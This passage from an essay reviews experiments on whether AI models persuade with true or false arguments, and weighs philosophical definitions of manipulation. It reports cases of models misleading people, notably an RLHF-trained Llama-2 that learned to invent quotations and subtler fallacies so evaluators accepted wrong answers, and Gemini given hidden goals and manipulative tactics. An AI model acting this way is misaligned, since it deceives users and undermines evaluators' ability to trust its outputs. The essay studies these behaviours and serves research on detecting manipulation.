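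Some of the questions would allow a better test. The sourdough puzzle contains all the facts needed to solve it, so an argument for day 5 must either contain a reasoning error or contradict the puzzle. An argument about which way a helium balloon moves in an accelerating car could instead rely on invented physics. Comparing the truth advantage for self-contained puzzles with that for questions about the world would help separate the effects of faulty reasoning from those of false facts. Jones and colleagues have released their transcripts, so other researchers could make this comparison.

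The results for individual questions show that a good argument can be less persuasive than a bad one. The number 0.999…, with nines continuing forever, is exactly equal to 1. One argument for this is that a third equals 0.333…, and multiplying both by three gives 1 and 0.999…. Yet advisors had more success persuading people that the two numbers differ. The false answer feels right, and a short argument may not overcome that feeling.

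Models had the opposite problem with the sourdough puzzle, conceding in 54 percent of conversations when they had to argue for day 5. Across all questions, they conceded in 8 percent of conversations when arguing for false answers but in only one of 1,467 when arguing for true ones. A truth advantage can therefore arise partly because the model fails to defend a falsehood. Leaving out the conversations in which models conceded reduces their overall advantage from ten percentage points to eight, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053). The link with confidence remains and is, if anything, stronger.

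### Learning that an advisor is unreliable

Readers who can't find a flaw in an argument can still distrust an advisor who has been wrong before. In the experiments, they distrusted such an advisor only when someone told them the correct answers.

| Final question | Feedback after each conversation? | Success after four right answers | Success after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
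| One the participant was unsure about (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

The ten-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. Without feedback, participants had rejected many of the false answers in the earlier conversations, but this didn't make them more cautious in the final one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

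In Experiment 1, participants rated the model that had been wrong four times at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still persuaded 61 percent of them on the final question. They also couldn't tell whether it had simply been wrong or had been instructed to mislead them.

People who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were more accurate at first, but were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, although the analysis didn't test whether they resisted false answers in particular.

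### Why truth helped human advisors

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants given the same instructions. In the final conversation, human advisors succeeded 65 percent of the time when arguing for true answers and 33 percent when arguing for false ones, compared with 78 and 63 percent for GPT-5. The gap between true and false answers was therefore 32 points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, but with only 263 final conversations, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

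Human advisors may do worse with falsehoods because they don't believe them. When they had to argue against their own original answer, they succeeded 74 percent of the time if the answer they argued for was true and 26 percent if it was false. When they defended their original answer, they succeeded 56 percent of the time if it was true and 43 percent if it was false. A person who thinks an answer is wrong may struggle to invent reasons for it or feel uncomfortable doing so. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, while human advisors conceded in about 6 percent of theirs.

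Human advisors also gave bad arguments for true answers. They made false statements in 35 percent of those conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the model. One explained that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Their truth advantage therefore doesn't simply measure how much better sound arguments do than flawed ones.

### Quizzes with money at stake

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so some may not have tried very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions involving trivia, illusions and forecasting. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers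 randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 89 percent of the time when that answer was right and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85 and 35 percent. These gaps overstate the advantage of arguing for the right answer. People who worked alone got 70 percent of the questions right, so many of those who chose a truthful persuader's answer would have chosen it anyway.

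The change in accuracy is a better measure. The last column of the table shows each change as a share of the largest change possible. Because 70.2 percent of answers were already right, accuracy could rise by at most 29.8 percentage points or fall by at most 70.2.

| Persuader | Correct answers | Change from working alone | Share of possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – | – |
| Claude, for right answers | 82.4% | +12.2 points | 41% |
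| Human, for right answers | 78.0% | +7.8 points | 26% |
| Claude, for wrong answers | 55.1% | −15.1 points | 22% |
| Human, for wrong answers | 62.4% | −7.8 points | 11% |

In percentage points, Claude lowered accuracy slightly more when it argued for wrong answers than it raised accuracy when it argued for right ones, while human persuaders changed accuracy equally in both directions. But there were more than twice as many right answers to change as wrong ones. Adjusting for that, both Claude and the human persuaders were about twice as effective when they argued for the right answer. This calculation is rough because it assumes that nobody moved away from the persuader's answer. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. When Claude argued for right answers, quiz takers followed it 89 percent of the time but answered correctly only 82 percent of the time, and those two figures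 should match. Using the higher figure would make the advantage of arguing for the right answer larger.

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasting questions with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. Readers' accuracy rose from 75.3 to 83.6 percent when the model argued for right answers and fell to 57.8 percent when it argued for wrong ones. The rise was 34 percent of the largest possible gain and the fall was 23 percent of the largest possible loss, so the advantage for truth was smaller than in the first experiment.

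Quiz takers grew more resistant to false arguments as they went on. With each question, they became about 1.6 points less likely to follow Claude's wrong recommendations, while they followed its right ones about as often as before. People who had firmly resisted one wrong recommendation were less likely to follow Claude later (60.5 percent, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise). This could simply mean that sceptical people resist repeatedly, but the same comparison showed almost no difference for human persuaders.

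Liu and colleagues also looked for features of Claude's messages that might explain its success. The clearest was its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used these words often, as we would expect if readers rely on cues. But the researchers counted the words without considering their context, and the words may go along with other features of Claude's writing.

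The study provides little evidence about whether readers notice faulty logic. An argument for a wrong trivia answer needs only an invented fact, and a quiz taker can resist it by remembering the right answer. Paying people to be accurate may make them think harder, but it can't give them facts they don't know.

### Arguments written by a model trained for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, from 2024, examines the reasoning more closely. The researchers trained Llama-2 to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, rewarding answers that a second model, trained on people's judgments or preferences, rated highly. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, with the story in front of them. In a similar experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for writing computer programs that passed two simple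 tests, and ten students evaluated the programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Overall error rate, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

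In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The model's accuracy had barely changed. The evaluators used the full three minutes both times, so they weren't making less effort.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One supported answer A at the start and B at the end. Others contained causal fallacies that evaluators frequently recognized. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their causal fallacies were subtler. The model also invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up quotations with economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

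These examples suggest that people catch crude fallacies and miss subtle ones. But the researchers didn't count how many arguments had a causal fallacy, an invented quotation or both, so their results don't show that fallacies alone caused the higher error rates. A consistent argument from invented evidence may contain no logical error, and evaluators could have caught the invention only by searching a story of several thousand words in three minutes.

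Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticized the training itself in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025. They examined the original code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the reward did not receive the stories. Training therefore could make Llama-2's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

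Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, using complete stories and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they found no sign that the model had learned to win approval with wrong answers. They didn't repeat the test with human evaluators. Their criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary training would produce such a misleading model, but people in the original study still accepted most of the model's wrong answers when they had the story in front of them.

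### Persuading with large numbers of facts

Political opinions can rarely be proved, but researchers can check the factual claims that models make to support them. In three experiments reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with political statements before and after talking with one of 19 models. The researchers then used a model to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

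Conversations were most persuasive when the researchers told the model to focus on facts and evidence. These conversations moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values were less effective. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

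Many of those claims were false. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was among the most persuasive models tested, but only 62 percent of its claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and that 30 percent of them would be inaccurate. That is nearly seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation in the study.

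The models' false claims don't seem to have made them persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the study, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the analysis adjusted for the total number of claims. The researchers therefore suspect that inaccuracy is a by-product of packing in so many claims.

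If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, readers are failing to recognize false facts. This is little evidence of whether they notice faulty logic, because the fact-checkers judged whether each claim was true, not whether it supported the conclusion. A model could score perfectly for accuracy by listing 25 accurate statistics that had almost no bearing on a policy.

Anthropic's earlier work on persuasion also didn't separate faulty logic from false facts. In 2024, the company asked its models for arguments of about 250 words and gave them to 3,832 people, according to its *Measuring model persuasiveness*. One of the four prompts called for logical reasoning, and another, the "deceptive" prompt, left the model free to make things up, according to Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024). Comparing these two prompts contrasts a logical style with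 invented facts. It doesn't isolate the effect of fallacies, because the deceptive arguments could have been valid and the "logical" ones could have contained fallacies.

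## Whether manipulation can be defined by fallacious argument

Stopping models from manipulating people, while still letting them persuade with good reasons, requires a way to tell the two apart. One proposal is that influence is manipulative when it works through fallacious argument. The philosopher Claudia Mills came close to this in a 1995 essay on politics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes. For Mills, manipulators offer what they know are "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound".

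Anyone defining manipulation precisely has to decide whether failed attempts count. If they do, a writer acts manipulatively by using a fallacious argument to try to change what a reader believes or does. If they don't, the argument must also succeed, and it must succeed because the reader thinks its reasons are better than they are.

Suppose a model gives the April argument about Harbour Road to two residents. One sees that a single month proves nothing and ignores the argument. The other's confidence that the cameras work rises from 50 percent to 70 percent. Under the attempt version, the model acted manipulatively towards both residents, while under the success version it manipulated only the second.

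### Why the definition is attractive

Intentions are hard to establish even in people, and researchers disagree about whether models have any. Fallacies, by contrast, can be found in the text itself, so an auditor can see that the April argument rests on two months of figures without knowing the model's intentions, if it has any, or how any reader reacted. Developers can also count fallacies before they release a model and train it to write fewer, as Mouchel and colleagues did. Counting them is difficult, though, since the two CoCoLoFa experts often disagreed about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all.

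The definition also seems to capture the common idea that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why that idea is hard to use by itself. Taken literally, it fits subliminal advertising and hypnosis as people imagine them, but hardly any of the everyday tactics that people call manipulative. If "bypassing reason" means any influence that isn't rational, it also covers dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulation. A fallacious argument falls between these extremes because readers do think about it, but their thinking goes wrong. The fallacy-based definition also excludes dressing up for an interview, since clothes aren't an argument.

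### Fallacies that don't manipulate anyone

A resident might honestly believe that the fall from five crashes to two proves the cameras work, and write to his neighbours to say so. He would be reasoning badly, but most people wouldn't say he was manipulating anyone.

Mills's requirement that the manipulator knows the argument is bad deals with this case, but philosophers disagree about whether to include it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some say that manipulators use reasons they themselves regard as bad, while others say the reasons must in fact be bad. Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

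If manipulation doesn't require knowing that an argument is fallacious, every fallacious argument that GPT-3.5 wrote after a plain request was manipulative, even if it was simply careless. A definition that requires this knowledge means an auditor has to look beyond the text, for example by showing the model its own argument in a separate conversation and asking whether it is sound. If the model finds the flaw, it was able to recognize it, but that doesn't prove it did so while writing.

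The resident who ignored the April argument raises a different problem. By the success version, nobody manipulated him. That sounds right, but it would be odd if his alertness also made the model's conduct acceptable. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk makes this objection to a rival definition, that manipulation is influence hidden from its target. He argues that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, not on how the target reacts. Otherwise a lucky discovery could turn a manipulative act into an innocent one, and targets who failed to notice a trick might share the blame. Governments might also conclude that they should educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

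The same objection applies to using the success version alone. The natural solution is to use the success version to judge what happened to a reader and the other version to judge what the writer did.

Even then, the success version leaves out people who see how an influence works and still give in to it. The retired statistician saw the flaw in the April argument but still ended at 70 percent. She never took its reasons to be good, so by the success version the writer didn't manipulate her. Similarly, Klenk describes a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear, but she begins to doubt whether she should stay childless. To include such people, the definition would have to cover any reader who moved further than the reasons justified. Researchers would then need to know how much movement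 the reasons justified, which for the April argument was about five points.

A pharmacist who tells customers that a drug is safe because many good tests found no harm is making an argument from ignorance, but isn't manipulating them. A definition of manipulation as fallacious argument therefore can't rely on a list of named patterns. Telling a fair argument from a fallacious one may require facts that aren't in the text, such as how good the tests were.

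Whether an argument counts as manipulation also depends on how it presents the evidence. Suppose the model had written, "Crashes fell from five to two in the first month, which is a small hint that the cameras work." This version uses the same figures as the April argument but doesn't overstate how strong they are as evidence, so the definition would not count it as manipulation.

### Manipulation without a fallacy

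Many tactics that people call manipulative don't involve a fallacious argument. One is to reason well from invented figures. Someone who defines manipulation as fallacious argument can reply that lying is a separate wrong and needs its own rule. That is reasonable, but the definition then leaves out the most persuasive tactic in Yeo and colleagues' experiment, which was inventing facts or selecting them misleadingly.

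The definition counts a misleading selection of facts as a fallacy, so it covers a model that mentions only the one clean drug test out of ten. But an auditor can find this kind of fallacy only if they know what the model left out, so in such cases the definition loses the advantage of being easy to check.

A writer can also mislead without leaving anything out. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor who doesn't want to give an expensive treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who wants any treatment that might improve her health. Instead of saying that 90 percent of patients survive it, the doctor says that 10 percent do not, and the patient decides it is too risky. The two statements contain the same information. The doctor gives no argument, so any bad reasoning was the patient's.

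To cover this case, the definition could include exploiting a reader's own bad reasoning. Gorin suggests a similar change to Mills's account because of another example. James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. James gives him the best arguments he can find against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. James never claims that atheism is a reason for suicide, but relies on Jacques already believing that it is.

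The wider definition also has counterexamples. In one, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends those months winning the friend's trust with sensible advice, true claims and sound arguments, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. The friend received only good reasons, but would feel manipulated if they found the plan in the man's diary. In another, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She argues persuasively for whatever policies are popular, wins, and then puts through climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies may have been the right ones.

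Gorin thinks these cases follow from Mills's own claim that manipulators judge arguments by whether they work. If so, manipulators will use a sound argument whenever it works better than a fallacious one.

A critic could say that the plan in each case is manipulative but the arguments are not. The man hid his intention to lie, and the candidate hid her main aim. Even if that is right, an auditor who read all their arguments would find no fallacies. The same would be true of a company whose chatbot gave excellent advice for a year so that customers would then believe a false advertisement.

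Nagging, sulking and charm can change what people do without using arguments, and people often call them manipulative. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely linked to an advisor's success. But a compliment such as "What a thoughtful question" isn't an argument, so it can't be valid or invalid.

### Three rival definitions

In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short when a person concentrates on something that matters less to the decision. The ideals are the manipulator's own, so the resident who believed his bad argument isn't a manipulator. A fallacious argument is then only one means of manipulation, along with lies, misplaced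 guilt and distraction.

Nagging and peer pressure are harder to fit into the theory, because their targets needn't have any false beliefs or unsuitable feelings. In 2025 Noggle broadened the theory to say that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. These include acting against one's better judgment, which is how Noggle thinks pressure works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it remains to be seen whether this will convince people.

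In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) defines an attempt to influence someone's choice as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a sign warning of deer on the road clearly isn't, and a vivid presentation about the advantages of a mortgage is somewhere in between. Sunstein deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open because how much reflection is enough depends on the question.

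One of Sunstein's examples is a campaign advertisement that quotes an opponent accurately but out of context, over frightening music, to make the opponent seem ridiculous and scary. Sunstein's definition can cover this advertisement whether or not it contains a fallacy, but it fits some fallacious arguments poorly. A reader might think about the Harbour Road figures for ten minutes and still draw the wrong conclusion, in which case the argument misled her even though it engaged her reflection.

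Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something, and who chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk first called this "careless" influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he switched to "indifference" because the earlier word suggested lazy people instead of clever schemers. *Interpersonal Manipulation* also objects to theories like Noggle's on the grounds that manipulators don't aim to violate standards of good belief, and that any violation is a side effect of choosing whatever works.

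The table applies these definitions to four cases. The fallacy-based definition is the attempt version without Mills's requirement of knowledge.

| Case | Fallacy-based | Noggle | Sunstein | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resident honestly believes the April argument and repeats it | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| An official has good data showing that the cameras work, but uses the April argument because it is catchier | Yes | Probably not | To some degree | Yes |
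| A camera company invents three years of figures | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| A man gives a friend sound arguments to prepare for a lie | No | Probably | Probably not | Yes |

The official is a problem for Noggle's original definition because she is trying to give people a belief she thinks is true. Gorin says Noggle overlooks this kind of well-meant manipulation. But Noggle can explain the man who prepares for a lie, at least at the time. The man intends to abuse his friend's trust, so he is encouraging a belief in his honesty that he thinks is mistaken.

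Klenk's definition fits all four cases best, but it also covers much harmless influence. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them the reasons, and Klenk counts that as manipulation. He accepts this result because he doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition. A regulator who adopted his definition would also need a rule about which kinds of manipulation to forbid.

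It is also the definition most directly connected to how developers train models. Training that rewards persuasion favours whatever changes people's minds, whether or not it shows them good reasons. Researchers could test for the resulting indifference to good reasons without settling whether models have intentions. They could give a model two simulated audiences, one persuaded by sound arguments and the other by fallacious ones. An indifferent model would switch to fallacious arguments for the second audience instead of keeping its arguments sound for both.

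### How AI researchers define manipulation

Among AI companies, Google DeepMind has published the most detailed definitions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rationally persuasive outputs give people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to make good decisions independently.

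This definition doesn't single out fallacies, but several of the tactics listed with it resemble them. Social conformity pressure can take the form of an appeal to majority. Fearmongering includes treating isolated incidents as trends, which is a hasty generalization. The list also includes false authority and cherry-picking. But an honest mistake in reasoning may not fit either category, since it neither gives a sound reason nor exploits a bias.

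Sound arguments can also count as manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues say that a persuader who uses technical terms the audience can't understand isn't persuading them rationally, even if the arguments are rational. They admit their distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. In the same conversation, a fitness coach might give a client solid evidence about the health benefits of exercise and also shame the client about their body.

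*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates harm done by the process of manipulation from harm done by its outcome. Manipulating someone damages their autonomy even if they end up better off, while rational persuasion can have bad results. Sound advice about diet, for instance, could lead someone to develop an eating disorder. Laws don't always treat the process as harmful in itself. The paper notes that the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

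Akbulut and colleagues measured process and outcome in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India, and made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

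Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after their conversations. They could then act on those views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. Another model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, pressure to conform, and "othering" (portraying a group as alien or bad).

The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3 percent of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal. Yet on public policy, the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views or acted on them. Both conditions usually had more effect than the cards. Results were less uniform in the other areas, where instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing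 their views about supplements.

People were less likely to change their views or act as the model wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it used othering or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

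Most of the eight tactics aren't fallacies, and the list leaves out false cause, hasty generalization and circular argument. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether fallacies persuade people, but it does show why counting suspicious features in a text is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on readers. The researchers call their outcome measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because they can't tell whether a participant responded to a manipulative tactic or a fair point.

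### What the possible results would mean

An experiment with closely matched sound and fallacious arguments could come out in three ways, and each would affect the definition differently.

If the sound argument about Harbour Road moved readers 20 points on average and the fallacious one moved them only 2, fallacious attempts at manipulation would mostly fail. The attempt version would still apply to them, just as attempted burglary is a crime even when the burglar doesn't get in. But a rule against fallacies would prevent little harm, because it would mostly apply to clumsy attempts, and skilled manipulators would already be using something else, such as invented facts.

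An average change of 2 points could still include some serious cases. Every reader might have moved 2 points, or one in ten might have moved 20 while the rest didn't move. In the second case, an argument read by a million people would mislead 100,000 of them. Researchers would need to look at individual changes as well as averages, and find out whether the same people fell for fallacies repeatedly.

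Now suppose both arguments move readers 12 points, the most damaging result for the fallacy-based definition. If an argument persuades just as well after a researcher removes its logical support, readers were probably responding to something the two versions share, such as the confident tone, the numbers or the conclusion itself. The sound argument then bypassed their reasoning as much as the fallacious one did, yet only the fallacious one counts as manipulative under the definition. If manipulation is wrong because it bypasses reason, the definition should cover the sound argument too.

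Defenders can point out that readers of the sound argument are better off because they have a good reason they could give if a neighbour challenged them. This benefit is a good reason to prefer models that argue soundly. But it concerns what readers received rather than how the text influenced them, and the friend of the man who planned to lie also received good reasons.

Equal averages also don't prove both arguments worked in the same way. Some readers might be persuaded by the sound version's logic, while different readers fall for the fallacious version because it seems simpler. Researchers could check this by varying the sound argument's strength. If readers change their views much more for 120 and 75 crashes than for 12 and 8, with everything else the same, they are responding to the evidence. If their views change equally for both, it is more likely that something else persuaded them.

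The third possibility is that fallacies persuade more than sound arguments, for example by moving readers 25 points instead of 20. Anyone paid to change minds would then have a reason to use them. Training that rewarded persuasion would also push a model toward fallacies, even if nobody intended it to. A rule against fallacies would have a clear purpose, because persuaders who followed it would persuade less. Fallacies would also be better evidence of indifference, since a persuader who cared only about results would use them more often than one who cared about giving good reasons.

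Even with this result, the definition would leave out lies, flattery and sound arguments used for hidden purposes. Readers might also respond differently to different fallacies. They could reject personal attacks, for example, but find a vague challenge to disprove some danger more convincing than facts. A single rule about "fallacious argument" would then be too broad for some tactics but badly needed for others.

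### Fallacy as one warning sign

The best reply for a defender is to treat fallacy as one warning sign of manipulation among several, not as its definition. Some philosophers already think about manipulation this way. *An Elusive Concept (2025)* raises the suspicion that no definition can capture it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Felicia Ackerman connects manipulation with features such as deceptiveness, pressure and interference with rational deliberation, but holds that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen similarly thinks that acts can be more or less like the clearest examples of manipulation, with no sharp boundary.

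This approach handles most of the counterexamples. The resident who honestly repeats the April argument shows only one sign, and the company that invents its figures shows a different one. A chatbot that gives sound advice to prepare for a false advertisement shows none in its arguments, but its operator's instructions would reveal the plan. Other signs could include omitting contrary evidence the model found, hiding a goal from the user, or giving different audiences incompatible reasons for the same conclusion.

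The weight of each sign depends on how much more often it appears in manipulative texts than in others. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 persuasive texts come from persuaders who don't care whether their arguments are good, and that a checker finds a fallacy in 45 percent of those texts and 15 percent of the rest. It flags 45 texts from indifferent persuaders and 135 from everyone else, so a flagged text has a 25 percent chance of coming from an indifferent persuader. This justifies a closer look, but not an accusation. If a second, independent sign is just as informative, a text with both signs has a 50 percent chance of coming from an indifferent persuader.

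Regulators might find such probabilities hard to work with, because a company needs to know in advance what it may not do. But regulators may not need a perfect definition. Sunstein has proposed a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation, and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose. A rule could forbid a few specific practices, such as instructing a model to use arguments it has identified as fallacious, without covering everything people call manipulation.

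Fallacies can also stop working as a warning sign once developers train models to avoid them. Mouchel and colleagues roughly halved Llama-2's rate of fallacies, but that training would not make a model more honest about its goals. Suppose similar training lowered the rate among indifferent persuaders from 45 percent to 15 percent, the same as everyone else's. A text with a fallacy would then have a 10 percent chance of coming from an indifferent persuader, the same as a text picked at random. Auditors would have to rely on evidence that this training doesn't affect, such as the instructions a model received or whether it changes its arguments for an audience that is easier to fool.
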